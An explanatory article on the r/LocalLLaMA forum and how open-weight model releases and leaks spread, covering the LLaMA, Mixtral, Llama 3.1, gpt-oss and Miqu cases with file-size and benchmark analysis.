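# r/LocalLLaMA and the spread of AI model releases and leaks

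## What r/LocalLLaMA is and how model news reaches it

r/LocalLLaMA is an online forum for people who run AI language models on their own computers. It is one of the many topic forums, or subreddits, that make up the site Reddit. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Most people reach such models through a company's service: ChatGPT, for example, runs on OpenAI's machines, and the user only sends it messages. Members of r/LocalLLaMA download the model itself and run it at home or at work, which keeps their data private and means that no company can change or withdraw the model later. They compare models and graphics cards, help each other with software, and pass on news of models that have just come out or may come out soon.

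The forum began in March 2023 and took its name from LLaMA, a language model that Meta had announced on February 24. Its stated purpose was to discuss that model, but members soon discussed much more. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models* (2024), which draws on the forum's posts up to January 2024, mentions threads on technology policy, general news and the commercial models of OpenAI and Anthropic. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) describes the forum as a hub for all downloadable models that people can run locally.

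### The LLaMA leak of March 2023

Meta published the code that runs LLaMA but restricted access to the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and a suitable program can run, copy or alter the model. Academics, government bodies, civil-society groups and industry laboratories could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. LLaMA came in four sizes, from about 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta reported that the 13-billion version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on most standard tests. Anyone who could get the weights would therefore have a good model that was nearly small enough to run on home hardware.

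The restriction held for about a week. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, someone posted a torrent of the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on March 3. A torrent is a set of files shared through BitTorrent, a system in which people download pieces from others who already have them. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) names the poster as "llamanon", who put the 7-billion and 65-billion versions into a running chatbot thread on 4chan's technology board. It gives the time as Thursday at about 9:45 p.m. in India, which would be March 2. It was still Thursday in Europe and America at that hour, so time zones do not explain the difference. March 3 is more likely, because Vincent (2023), in *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*, places the leak a week after the announcement.

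The files spread within days. On March 3 someone proposed on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that Meta add the download link to LLaMA's documentation. The next day someone else proposed adding links to copies on Hugging Face, the main website for hosting and describing models. Meta sent takedown requests for those copies on March 6, calling them unauthorized distribution, and Hugging Face removed them. On March 20 Meta filed a copyright complaint against a GitHub project whose script downloaded the weights, and GitHub took the project down the next day. These takedowns did not affect the torrent, which has no single host to receive a complaint.

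After the leak, Meta said it would keep sharing its research openly (Fortune, *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*, 2023), and in July 2023 it released Llama 2 with weights that the public could download and, within limits, use commercially. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, lists the first LLaMA at the start of a timeline of key open-weight models, although its weights became public through the leak and not under its license.

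r/LocalLLaMA played no part in that first step. The posts that Lee and colleagues collected begin on March 10, 2023, a week after the torrent. On that same day the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on ordinary computers. By then the weights were easy to find, and the practical question for a hobbyist was how to get them to run.

### Weights, file sizes and formats

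An open-weight model is one whose developer lets the public download its weights. Open source, in the stricter sense that Lambert uses, also requires the training data and code, so that others can study the model or rebuild it from the ground up. Meta's later Llama models and those of the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek are open-weight, while OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, also comes with its data and code. Neither term covers a leaked model, because its developer never opened it to the public, even though people can download it.

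Whether a member can run a given model depends mostly on its size in memory, and the arithmetic is short:

file size in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

"Parameters" here means the number of weights, and the division by 8 converts bits to bytes. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes 70 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 140 billion bytes, or 140 gigabytes (GB). A high-end graphics card for home use typically has 24 GB of memory, so holding the model would take six cards. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a smaller set of values. This shrinks the file in proportion, but the model's answers usually get somewhat worse, especially at very few bits per weight.

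| Bits per weight | Size of a 70-billion-parameter model | 24 GB cards needed for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB | 6 |
| 8 | 70 GB | 3 |
| 4 | 35 GB | 2 |
| 2.4 | 21 GB | 1 |

At 2.4 bits the model fits on a single card and leaves about 3 GB of memory for the text of the conversation. The figure is fractional because it is an average, since the software gives more bits to some weights than to others. The labels on real files are also approximate. A Llama model with 8.03 billion parameters, in a common format that users call "4-bit", takes up about 4.9 billion bytes, or about 4.9 bits per weight, because the file also stores the scaling factors that turn the rounded values back into usable numbers. Someone who finds an unexplained file and can guess its bits per weight can estimate the number of parameters from its size, and so narrow down which known models it could be related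 to.

People often share quantized models as GGUF files. This format, which llama.cpp and related programs read, packs the weights and the settings needed to run them into one file. Most of these files are hosted on Hugging Face, where each model has a page called a model card. The uploader can describe the model's origin, license and test results there, so the card's reliability depends on the uploader.

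A magnet link doesn't need such a page. It is a line of text containing a hash, a short code computed from the files, which a BitTorrent program uses to find other people who have exactly those files. If the data changes, the code no longer matches, which protects downloaders against damaged or altered copies. But the hash doesn't show who made the model or whether the person sharing it had the right to.

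### Size and moderation

The forum's comment count is better documented than its member count. Lee and colleagues gathered 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 10, 2023 to January 30, 2025, or about 76 posts and more than a thousand comments a day, after removing bots, deleted items and one-word replies. *LocalLLaMA-comments*, an archive by the Hugging Face user pszemraj, holds 1,508,942 comments up to March 3, 2026. Stricter filtering by Lee and colleagues may explain some of the difference, so the two totals cannot be used to calculate a growth rate. Reddit's ranking of subreddits by size does indicate growth, with the forum in the top 5 percent in the 2024 study and the top 1 percent on April 28, 2025.

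The highest membership figure, more than 500,000, comes from an undated item on TokenFeed, a site of short news summaries. Another undated TokenFeed item, *r/LocalLLaMA deploys automod to fight the slop it helped create*, gives approximately 300,000. The figures may come from different times, but without dates this can't be confirmed, so half a million is best treated as a rough order of magnitude.

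There is similarly little information about who runs the forum. TokenFeed reports that a former moderator deleted the forum's official server on Discord, a group-chat service, and that the current moderators opened a new one with a bot that lets members try open models. It doesn't give the former moderator's name or any dates.

The moderators have also tightened the rules for posting. TokenFeed describes a stricter limit on self-promotion and minimum levels of karma, Reddit's running tally of the votes a user has received. Both rules are aimed at machine-written spam and low-effort advertising, and Reddit's automatic moderation tool immediately removes posts that break them. AI-Radar's *A Cleaner Environment for On-Premise LLMs* reports that the moderators judged the changes favorably after a week, and that regular contributors and readers of the newest posts noticed them most. That judgment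 follows a short trial and comes from the people who wrote the rules. The karma minimum also affects model news, because an anonymous source would probably use a new account and can no longer count on posting directly from one.

### From a file to a headline

Model news usually appears in public somewhere else before it reaches r/LocalLLaMA. A developer uploads weights to Hugging Face, a programmer adds support for an unannounced model to a public code project, or an employee writes something on social media. A member of the forum notices and posts about it, often with only a title and a link. One forum post archived on Hugging Face, dated May 19, 2023, announced a model named WizardVIcunaAlpacaOasstMegaKoalaGpt4Lora and linked to its Hugging Face page. The account that posted it has the same name as the account that hosts the model, so the maker seems to have posted the news. The post reached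 a score of 3. On June 24, 2025, a member posted a screenshot of an X post in which a Google researcher asked what people wanted from the next version of Gemma, Google's open-weight model. That post reached a score of 110.

Votes then determine how many people see the post. Reddit combines members' up and down votes into a score, and posts with high scores rise to the top of the page. Few people read all of the roughly 76 new posts a day, so this ranking matters a good deal. A score measures interest, though, and people are often very interested in things that nobody can check yet. In July 2024, a post saying that a model called WizardLM 3 was coming soon had 418 points and 73 comments, with no release date or description of what the model could do. On the same day, a post about FlashAttention-3, a technique for running models faster that came with a published paper, had 146 points and 22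 comments.

Members use the comments to check model news. They open the link, look at file sizes and settings, ask where the poster got the information, and download the model if one is available. Checking was simple for the models that the French company Mistral released as bare magnet links, but much harder for Miqu, a model of unknown origin that appeared in January 2024.

Newsletters and reporters spread the news further. AI News, a daily newsletter, uses language models to summarize what people say about AI on social media, in chat groups and on Reddit. For its July 13, 2024 issue, *We Solved Hallucinations* (2024), it checked 7 subreddits, 384 Twitter accounts and 29 Discord servers, and estimated that it had saved its readers 276 minutes. For *OpenAI releases Deep Research API (o3/o4-mini)* (2025), an issue from June 2025, it checked 9 subreddits, 449 Twitter accounts and 29 Discord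 servers. The 2024 issue lists r/LocalLLaMA first among its subreddits, and the newsletter has also run a separate "/r/LocalLlama Recap". Each recap entry gives the post's title, score and comment count with a summary of a few lines, so readers can follow the forum's main stories without opening Reddit.

AI News admitted in the July 2024 issue that its Reddit summaries were full of links that led to the wrong place. A Reddit address contains the subreddit's name and the post's title, but Reddit uses only a seven-character code in the middle to find the post. AI News demonstrated this by changing the name and title in an address and still reaching the same post. When a language model copied an address and got one character of the code wrong, the link still looked right but could open an unrelated post. AI News said that it had fixed the fault, but older issues may still contain wrong links.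 When using them to trace a story, it is worth comparing the title in the newsletter with the title of the post that opens.

The same issue also gives conflicting figures for FlashAttention-3's speed, which are harder to notice than wrong links. The Twitter recap describes it as 1.5 to 2 times faster, in line with the announcement by Tri Dao, one of its developers. The Reddit recap describes it as 2 to 4 times faster than previous methods. Someone who read only the Reddit recap would have seen a speedup up to twice as large as the one Dao announced.

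Press coverage can put readers further from the original source. Fortune's March 8, 2023 article on the LLaMA leak relied on Vice for the claim that this was the first such leak from a major technology company, and on The Verge for the case for open research. News of the 4chan post had passed through at least two newsrooms before it reached Fortune's readers.

r/LocalLLaMA could hold any of three positions along this path. It could be the origin of model news, the place where most interested people first hear it, or the place where they test a model and settle what it is worth. These are separate claims and they call for separate evidence. The time stamp on a file or a code change can show that something was public before anyone posted it to the forum. Where people first heard of it leaves hardly any trace, and scores and comment counts are a poor substitute. Judgment leaves the most behind,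 in the form of test results and arguments that others can repeat. For the first LLaMA the question of origin has an easy answer, because the forum did not exist yet. It did exist when Mistral began posting magnet links and when Miqu appeared, and by then its members were actively looking for new models.

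## Mistral's magnet links and models found before launch

Mistral AI, a start-up in Paris, made a habit of publishing models before explaining them. On December 8, 2023, it posted a magnet link on X with no other text. The link led to an 87 GB download containing a model called Mixtral-8x7b-32kseqlen, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Mixtral of experts*. Mistral published a description three days later.

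Until then, people who downloaded the files had no model card, test scores, license terms or instructions, but they could infer some details from the file name. "32kseqlen" suggested that the model could take in about 32,000 tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text) at once, and "8x7b" suggested eight parts of 7 billion parameters each. The same day, VentureBeat's *Mistral AI bucks release trend by dropping torrent link* (2023) quoted a Reddit post that identified the design as a mixture of experts, with two of the eight experts working on each token. The article does not name the subreddit, so the post can't be credited to r/LocalLLaMA.

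The poster was right about the design. Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023) explains that each layer of the model contains eight groups of weights, called "experts", and a small network called a router. For every token, the router picks two experts and the model adds their outputs. Mixtral has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion of them per token, so it runs about as fast as a 12.9-billion-parameter model. It still needs memory for all 46.7 billion, because the router may pick any expert for the next token.

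### How users got Mixtral running

One user copied the torrent's contents to Hugging Face in 11 pieces, with a command for joining them and a reminder to compare the result with the hash in Mistral's release file. People who didn't use BitTorrent could then get the model and check that nobody had altered it. When Mistral opened its own Hugging Face page, the user added a notice asking people to download from there instead.

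Running the files was harder because existing programs did not support the model's design. DiscoResearch, a group of open-model developers, uploaded its first files on December 8 and kept correcting them the next day, according to the commit history of its *mixtral-7b-8expert* (2023). On the model's page, *Mixtral 7b 8 Expert*, the group described the version as preliminary and credited another programmer's early code with helping to find a working setup. It also listed test scores, including 71.7 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. To load the model, users had to let Python code from the page run on their computers, which is a security risk when the code comes from strangers.

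That arrangement soon caused a problem. One user was impressed by the model on the first day, but on the second it failed a riddle and wrote faulty code. DiscoResearch had updated the Python files, though not the weights, following equations from papers on other mixture-of-experts models, and the user's software had replaced the old files with the new ones. In the discussion on Hugging Face, a developer agreed that the update did not match Mistral's original implementation and offered to undo it. The developer also said that benchmark scores had been a few percent higher with the update, so anyone choosing by score alone would have kept the wrong version. The user had noticed the difference with a private set of questions and had hesitated to report it without a score as evidence.

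The user had first heard of the converted files on Discord and posted the early results to r/Oobabooga, a subreddit for a different program that runs local models, so at least part of the testing happened outside r/LocalLLaMA.

Mistral's write-up of December 11 removed much of the guesswork. The company had submitted code to vLLM, an open-source program for running models on servers, and released a second version of Mixtral trained to follow instructions. Users then made smaller, quantized copies, which store each weight in fewer bits. At 16 bits per weight, Mixtral needs about 94 GB, which nearly fills four 24 GB graphics cards. At 4 bits it needs about 23 GB. When rishabh27 asked in *Download the model* how to get Mixtral in the same form as a quantized Llama 2 file, another user pointed to GGUF copies by TheBloke, a prolific uploader of quantized models.

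### The other magnet links

Mistral had released a model this way before Mixtral, according to a note Willison wrote in December 2023. Its only earlier language model was Mistral 7B, from September of that year. A later news report, *Mistral AI Floats New Mixtral 8x22B Generative AI Model*, says the practice began with Mixtral 8x7B, which cannot be right if Willison's note is.

Mixtral 8x22B followed in April 2024. *Mistral tweet a magnet link for mixtral-8x22b* (Willison, 2024), a note dated April 10, described the bare link as the company's "now standard operating procedure". The download was 281 GB. Willison gave the context length, 65,536 tokens, only as a rumor from Twitter. A copy reached Hugging Face soon afterward, and by the next day the programmer Prince Canuma had made a quantized version for Apple computers, according to *Mixtral 8x22B just released, already running on MLX*. That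 post says the quantized version should run on a Mac with at least 96 GB of memory, enough to hold a 4-bit file of about 70 GB, though Canuma recommended 128 to 192 GB. It also places the model's performance between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the best commercial models of the time, but gives no scores.

Mistral released Pixtral, which reads images as well as text, on September 11, 2024. It again posted an unlabeled torrent link, but it also presented the model that day at an event in San Francisco. Willison (2024), in *46 posts tagged “mistral”*, found little information in the post itself and recommended a 25 GB copy on Hugging Face, which its uploaders labeled unofficial. The release notes of a software library that Mistral maintains had more details. At 16 bits per weight, 25 GB corresponds to about 12.5 billion parameters, in line with the model's full name, Pixtral 12B.

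### Estimating a model's size from its files

Mixtral 8x22B shows how this kind of estimate can go wrong. *Mistral AI Floats New Mixtral 8x22B Generative AI Model* gave the size as 176 billion parameters (8 × 22 billion). Reddit users quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral AI drops new mixture of experts model with a torrent link* suggested 130 billion. Neither number matches the size of the download, assuming Mistral stored each weight in 16 bits (2 bytes).

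| Basis of the estimate | Total parameters | File size at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 22 billion | 176 billion | 352 GB |
| Reddit users' suggestion | 130 billion | 260 GB |
| The 281 GB download | about 140 billion | 281 GB |
| Mistral's own figure, published a week later | 141 billion | 282 GB |

The Reddit figure may come from confusing two units. VentureBeat reported the download as 262 GB, not 281. Many programs count in gibibytes (GiB) of 1,073,741,824 bytes but label them "GB", and 262 GiB equals 281 GB. Reading 262 as ordinary gigabytes and dividing by 2 bytes per parameter gives 131 billion parameters. The first Mixtral's "87 GB" was similarly ambiguous. It makes sense as 87 GiB, or 93.4 billion bytes, which matches 46.7 billion parameters at 2 bytes each.

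The 176 billion figure has a different cause. The experts in a Mixtral model share some of their parts, and multiplying by eight counts those parts eight times. The two official figures for Mixtral 8x7B are enough to work out how much they share. Let S be the shared parameters and E the parameters of one expert, both in billions:

S + 8E = 46.7 (everything in the file)

S + 2E = 12.9 (what the model uses for one token)

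Subtracting the second line from the first gives 6E = 33.8, so E is about 5.6 and S is about 1.6. The "7b" in the name therefore refers to the shared parts plus a single expert, about 7.3 billion parameters. If "22B" means the same thing in the larger model, then S + E = 22 and S + 8E = 140.6. E is then about 16.9 and S about 5.1, which puts about 39 billion parameters in use per token, matching Mistral's own figure. A reader could have worked out both the total and the number in use per token from just the file size and the name before Mistral announced them.

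### What the bare links gained and cost

The links got Mistral a lot of attention. Gizmodo's *Buzzy Startup Just Dumps AI Model That Beats GPT-3.5* describes memes and compliments on X, including one commentator's approving summary, "No blog, no sizzle, no description". Jay Scambler, an advocate of open-source AI, told VentureBeat that the buzz was probably the point. The timing helped, since Google had launched its Gemini models that week with a demonstration video that drew heavy criticism for its editing. But Mixtral was also strong and free to download, and Mistral had just reached a valuation of about $2 billion, so the magnet link doesn't explain all of the attention.

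Mistral also got free outside testing within a day, though the quality was uneven. A short text file in the torrent could have prevented both DiscoResearch's faulty update and the mistaken 176 billion figure.

Missing license terms matter more to a company than to a hobbyist. Mixtral 8x7B turned out to have the Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use, but someone who downloaded it on December 8 could not have learned that, or the model's safety limits, from the link. Mistral reported tests for social bias in its write-up and warned that the model will follow any instruction unless a prompt restricts it. For the first Mixtral, this information came only three days after the weights, but the weights were public throughout that time and a torrent cannot be recalled.

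A bare link can also look like a leak, since either may come without a license or an announcement. But Mistral posted its link from the company's own X account.

Even in 2024, Mistral released many models more conventionally. Between Mixtral 8x22B and Pixtral, Willison logged five that came with a description and license terms or an official download page. Two had significant restrictions. Codestral's license ruled out commercial use, and Mistral Large 2's weights were free only for research and other noncommercial purposes. In September 2025, as Willison (2025) noted, Mistral put Magistral Small 1.2 on Hugging Face under Apache 2.0 with a brief announcement on X, and kept the larger Magistral Medium closed. The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model* describes a full product launch in which Mistral itself gave the parameter counts, 675 billion in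 total and 41 billion used per token.

### Llama 3.1: leaked weights and early test scores

A developer that releases a model by magnet link chooses the day it becomes public. Meta lost that choice with Llama 3.1. On July 22, 2024, the day before the launch, AI News reported that the weights, test results and model card were already circulating. The weights and test results became public by different routes, and r/LocalLLaMA played a different part in each.

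The weights appeared elsewhere first. A thread on r/LocalLLaMA offered the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, through a Hugging Face link, a magnet link and a torrent file, and credited a 4chan thread. AI News recorded a score of 589 and 314 comments for the r/LocalLLaMA thread. A commenter in another thread said that a Hugging Face repository containing the model had been visible two days earlier. That is a plausible explanation for how someone got the files, but it rests on that one comment.

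Some members doubted that the files were genuine, and others wondered whether Meta had leaked them on purpose for publicity. The size of the download was some evidence that the files were genuine. It was 764 GiB, or 820 GB, which at 16 bits means about 410 billion parameters, within about 1 percent of the expected number. A matching size doesn't prove that a file is authentic, but a hoaxer would have had to produce and share 820 GB of data. Few members could test the model by running it. One planned to use seven 24 GB cards, with a total of 168 GB, but even a 4-bit version would take up about 203 GB, so part of it would have had to be kept in slower memory.

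Members also found a change to the download script in Meta's public GitHub code that listed base and instruction-following versions of the 405-billion-parameter model. Because this came from Meta's own project, unlike the 4chan files, it was good evidence that a release was close.

The test scores are stronger evidence that r/LocalLLaMA was a source of news. Dataconomy (2024) reported that they had leaked on the forum, and Neowin's *Leaked benchmarks suggest Meta Llama 3.1 405B model may outperform OpenAI's GPT-4o* named only Reddit as its source. But the forum thread was titled "Azure Llama 3.1 benchmarks", after Microsoft's cloud service, and AI News attributed the results to Microsoft. It seems that the press found the scores on the forum but that they originated elsewhere.

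AI News also reported that the model had scored 94.4 percent on MMLU. This can't be correct, because the table that Dataconomy reproduced splits MMLU into four subject groups, and the 405-billion-parameter model's best result in any of them is 89.8 percent. *LLaMa* (Matuschak, 2024) lists the launch scores, which can be compared with the leaked ones. The leaked MMLU figures here are plain averages of the four groups. HumanEval is a test of writing short programs.

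| Model and test | Leaked score | Launch score |
|---|---|---|
| 405B, MMLU | 85.6 | 88.6 |
| 405B, HumanEval | 85.4 | 89.0 |
| 70B, MMLU | 82.4 | 86.0 |
| 8B, HumanEval | 68.3 | 72.6 |

The leak was a fairly good guide to the model's level, though every launch score is 3 to 4 points higher. Dataconomy and Neowin both said the leaked scores were for the base models, before training to follow instructions, and expected the later versions to do better. Differences in how Microsoft and Meta ran the tests could also explain some of the gap.

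The leak was less reliable on the claim that made headlines, that Llama might beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, because it suggested a clearer win than Llama got. The leaked table showed the 405-billion-parameter model ahead on 10 of 13 tests. Its lead on MMLU came mostly from science and technology, where GPT-4o had an oddly low 69.6 percent, identical to the score listed for the older Llama 3 70B. At launch, GPT-4o scored 88.7 on MMLU to Llama's 88.6, and was slightly ahead on HumanEval.

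### OpenAI's gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Shortly before the launch, people noticed repositories with those names on Hugging Face. TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent* says the accounts hosting them included some belonging to OpenAI staff, and that the repositories soon disappeared, though screenshots remained. OpenAI had been preparing the release with Hugging Face, the makers of llama.cpp and many other partners, so much of the material was in place before it was meant to be public.

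The details that spread came from the larger model's configuration file, a short text file that specifies how a program should assemble the weights. It listed 36 layers and 128 experts, 4 of them active for each token. All three numbers match the table in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). The same page includes a sample conversation in which a user mentions that details have leaked in the last couple of days and asks the model how many experts it has per layer. The model calls its browsing tool 28 times and finds the answer in an article about the leak.

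Users were less accurate when they made claims beyond what the file contained. A thread on Hacker News, a technology forum, preserved by frontpage (2026), linked to a post on X about the discovery. One commenter said that the 120b model was a mixture of experts but that the 20b model was "dense", meaning that it used all its parameters for every token. The smaller model is also a mixture of experts and uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters for each token. Another commenter later added the correct figures. Others joked that OpenAI had exposed the files "accidentally on purpose", but offered no evidence.

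The configuration file also did not show how the model would behave if someone trained it for harm. OpenAI published that information at launch. It had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b on biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might, and found that they did not reach the level its safety policy classes as high capability. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, on most of the biology tests at least one existing open model already nearly matched the altered version.

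The file-size method works only if the number of bits per weight is known. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss-120b* lists 116.83 billion parameters and a size of 60.8 GiB, or about 65 GB. OpenAI had released the model already quantized, at an average of about 4.5 bits per weight. Anyone who assumed the usual 16 bits would have estimated about 33 billion parameters, less than a third of the actual number.

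## The Miqu leak and how a leaked model is authenticated

Miqu is a 70-billion-parameter model that an anonymous user uploaded to Hugging Face in January 2024. For about three days, the public could only guess who had made it. Miqu never had an official release, so people couldn't compare the leak with an official version, as they could when Meta and OpenAI released Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss soon after those leaks.

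### January 28 to 31, 2024

The user miqudev posted the files on or about January 28 under the name miqu-1-70b. An anonymous 4chan user linked to them the same day. VentureBeat suggested that the 4chan user might also be miqudev, but gave no evidence. The date is fairly certain because AI News' *RWKV "Eagle" v5* (2024) summarized Discord messages from January 27 and 28 that discuss the model.

miqudev uploaded only quantized copies. The model card, *miqu 70b*, has a few lines of settings and describes the model as the first in a "potential series". It mentions a context of about 32,000 tokens and recommends Mistral's prompt format, the markers that a chat model expects around each message. It names no maker and no license.

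Over the next two days, people on X shared test scores for the model that came close to those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, asked on LinkedIn whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Some people suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model, since the company was already known for releasing models without explanation.

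On January 31, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" in a post on X. Slashdot's *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance* (2024) brought the news to a wider technical audience the same day.

r/LocalLLaMA is missing from the press accounts. VentureBeat follows the story from Hugging Face to 4chan, X and LinkedIn, and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* mentions only the first two as places where the files appeared. Reddit did play some part. A Hugging Face user who asked for the model's removal wrote that "the reddit community" had suspected a Mistral leak. This user's link to Mensch's post also contains the address of a Reddit thread that displayed the post, so the user probably read the confirmation on Reddit. But the address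 doesn't include the name of the subreddit.

The only certain evidence of r/LocalLLaMA's involvement is a comment about Miqu's license, which the publisher of a derived model cited for more information. This does not show that the forum's members found or tested Miqu before others did. The early debate is better documented on Discord, where members of TheBloke's server disagreed about whether Miqu was a leaked Mistral Medium or a fine-tuned Llama 2, and about how good it was.

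### The evidence before Mensch's post

Mistral Medium was the obvious candidate because Mistral had kept its weights secret and, since December 2023, had offered it only through its own servers. Users who tried both models found their answers similar, although Miqu seemed weaker on harder tasks. The name and the prompt format also suggested Mistral, but miqudev had chosen the name and written the model card, and a hoaxer could have done the same. One user later claimed to have gotten Miqu to output a different prompt format that produced much better answers, so the card may have given the wrong format.

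The test scores attracted more attention. On January 30 an X user called N8 Programs reported that Miqu had scored 83.5 on EQ-Bench, higher than any model except GPT-4 (quoted in TechBriefly's *Mistral Medium leak unveils Miqu 70b and Mistral 70b*, 2024). In EQ-Bench, a model rates how strongly a character in a short scene feels each of several emotions, and its score depends on how close the ratings come to a set of reference answers. N8 Programs ran the test at home on a 4-bit copy, so the original model would probably have scored slightly higher.

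N8 Programs added that EQ-Bench scores correlate at 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and at 0.94 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. Even with correlations this high, individual models can be exceptions, and Miqu may have been one. AI News soon reported that it scored 74 on MMLU, only about 2 points above DiscoResearch's early result for Mixtral.

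On January 31 another X user, anton, wrote that Miqu ranked just below Mistral Medium on MT-Bench. Second State, a company that makes software for running models, quotes the post. MT-Bench uses a strong language model, usually GPT-4, to grade out of 10 a model's answers to two-part questions on subjects such as writing, reasoning and mathematics. anton also measured a score of about 61 percent for Miqu on HumanEval, the programming test.

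None of these tests can establish who made a model, because unrelated models often score alike. Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, for example, had almost the same MMLU score.

Similar answers are somewhat better evidence, but they had two other possible explanations. Someone could have paid for access to Mistral Medium and trained another model to imitate its answers, a method called distillation. Or someone could have fine-tuned Llama 2, training it further on a smaller set of examples, and ended up with a similar style. AI News judged on January 30 that the model could be a leak or a distillation, "not proven either way".

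The most useful technical clue concerned Llama 2. *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat*, a Hugging Face page with further quantized copies, includes a log of tests from 1:40 a.m. on January 29. The tester also reported Miqu's perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. Miqu's perplexity was below 4 on passages of 512 tokens, close to Llama 2 70B's. Code Llama 70B, a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further for programming, scored about 5.5 or higher. The tester concluded that Miqu looked like a fine-tuned Llama 2.

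That was close to the truth, though an unrelated model of similar quality could have had the same perplexity. The tester's log also lists the model as "Mistral_Medium", which was still a guess on January 29.

Comparing the weights directly would have been more convincing. Llama 2's weights were public, and a model trained from them usually has measurably similar weights. The public could not make the same comparison with Mistral Medium.

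### What Mensch confirmed and left open

According to Mensch, the leaked files were a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral wanted to offer a model to a few selected customers quickly, so it retrained this one from Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster. Pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, ended on the day Mistral released Mistral 7B in September 2023, about four months before the leak.

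Mensch's post is much stronger evidence than any of the test scores. Mistral could compare the files with its own copy, and it had little reason to invent a leak by a customer. The watermark, a hidden mark that lets a maker recognize its model, may have helped. If Mistral gave each customer a different mark, the mark could also have shown whose copy had leaked. Mensch did not explain how the watermark worked or whether each customer's was different, so outsiders could not check it.

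The post does not mention Mistral Medium, but AI News' *Model* ran the headline "Miqu confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint" (a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training). It also wrote that Mensch had confirmed the model's test results, which are not in the post either. Second State treated Miqu and Mistral Medium as the same model.

The leaked model was plausibly an early version of Mistral Medium, since the two gave similar answers and Mistral Medium went on sale about two and a half months after the leaked model finished pretraining. But Mistral could also have trained two separate models on much of the same data. The phrase "retrained from Llama 2" is a little vague. It most likely means that Mistral started with Llama 2's weights and continued training on a large scale, which would fit the perplexity result. Mensch named neither the customer nor the employee,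 and did not say whether the employee was miqudev.

The case shows how little control a developer keeps once a customer has the weights. A business may have good reasons to want them, such as keeping medical or financial records off another company's servers. But any employee who can read the file can copy it, and a contract or watermark only helps after a leak. LLaMA had also leaked in 2023, after Meta gave the weights to approved researchers. Quantization made a leak easier still by shrinking the model enough to run on home graphics cards.

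A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers avoids this risk, although customers can still collect the model's answers for distillation. The leak probably did limited damage to Mistral, because the model was old and the company had, in Mensch's words, "made good progress since".

### Should the files stay online?

Mensch commented on miqudev's page that the uploader "might consider attribution", but did not publicly ask Hugging Face to remove the files. The Decoder reported that Mistral appeared to have no plans to have the model removed, and that nobody knew whether an official, licensed release would follow.

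Some users wanted Hugging Face to act anyway. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion on the model's page, one user proposed giving miqudev a deadline to explain where the files came from. If no explanation came, the user wrote, Hugging Face should take the files down out of respect for Mistral's contributions to open models. The user also warned of a dangerous precedent that would discourage other organizations from contributing. This is the best argument for removal, because Hugging Face depends on companies that choose to publish there.

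Most of the replies opposed removal. Several people pointed out that others had already downloaded the files, and some promised to upload them again or share them by torrent. Removal could not undo the leak, as Meta had found with LLaMA, but taking the page off the main hosting site would have made the model harder to find.

Another reply claimed that Llama 2 would not exist without the leak of the first LLaMA. That is hard to support, because Meta had already been giving LLaMA to researchers and may have planned a wider release anyway. A longer reply acknowledged real concerns about ethics, copyright and security, but argued that outsiders could learn from the model by taking it apart. One user advised Hugging Face to ask Mistral before doing anything, which seems sensible, since Mistral was the injured party and its chief executive had already visited the page.

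### Copies and derivatives

Most tools for training or combining models work with 16-bit weights, but miqudev had published only quantized ones. The user 152334H converted them back to 16 bits. Labonne called the result "a good unquantized version", but the conversion could not restore the precision lost to rounding, so the new file was larger and easier to use with these tools but no more accurate than the quantized one. For example, if quantization turns 0.37 into 0.4, converting the number back gives 0.4000.

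Senku-70B is a later fine-tuned version of Miqu whose maker reported an EQ-Bench score of 84.89. The improvement is uncertain because N8 Programs had measured 83.5 for Miqu itself and AI News gave 84.5. Those two scores differ by more than Senku's lead over the higher one.

wolfram, in *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, describes a stranger derivative, made without any further training. Miqu has 80 layers, which process the text one after another. wolfram took layers 1 to 40, 21 to 60 and 41 to 80 and stacked the three groups, so the middle 40 layers appear twice. The new model has 120 layers, half again as many as the original. Llama 2 70B has about 69 billion parameters, and 69 × 1.5 is 103.5, which explains the "103b" in the name. Every one of those parameters is a copy of one already in Miqu.

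None of these people had a clear license to pass on. Senku's page lists a Creative Commons license that requires credit, but in the page's text the maker releases their changes with no conditions. Neither set of terms could cover Mistral's part of the model. The derivative that cites r/LocalLLaMA is listed only as having the same license as miqudev's upload, but that upload had no license.

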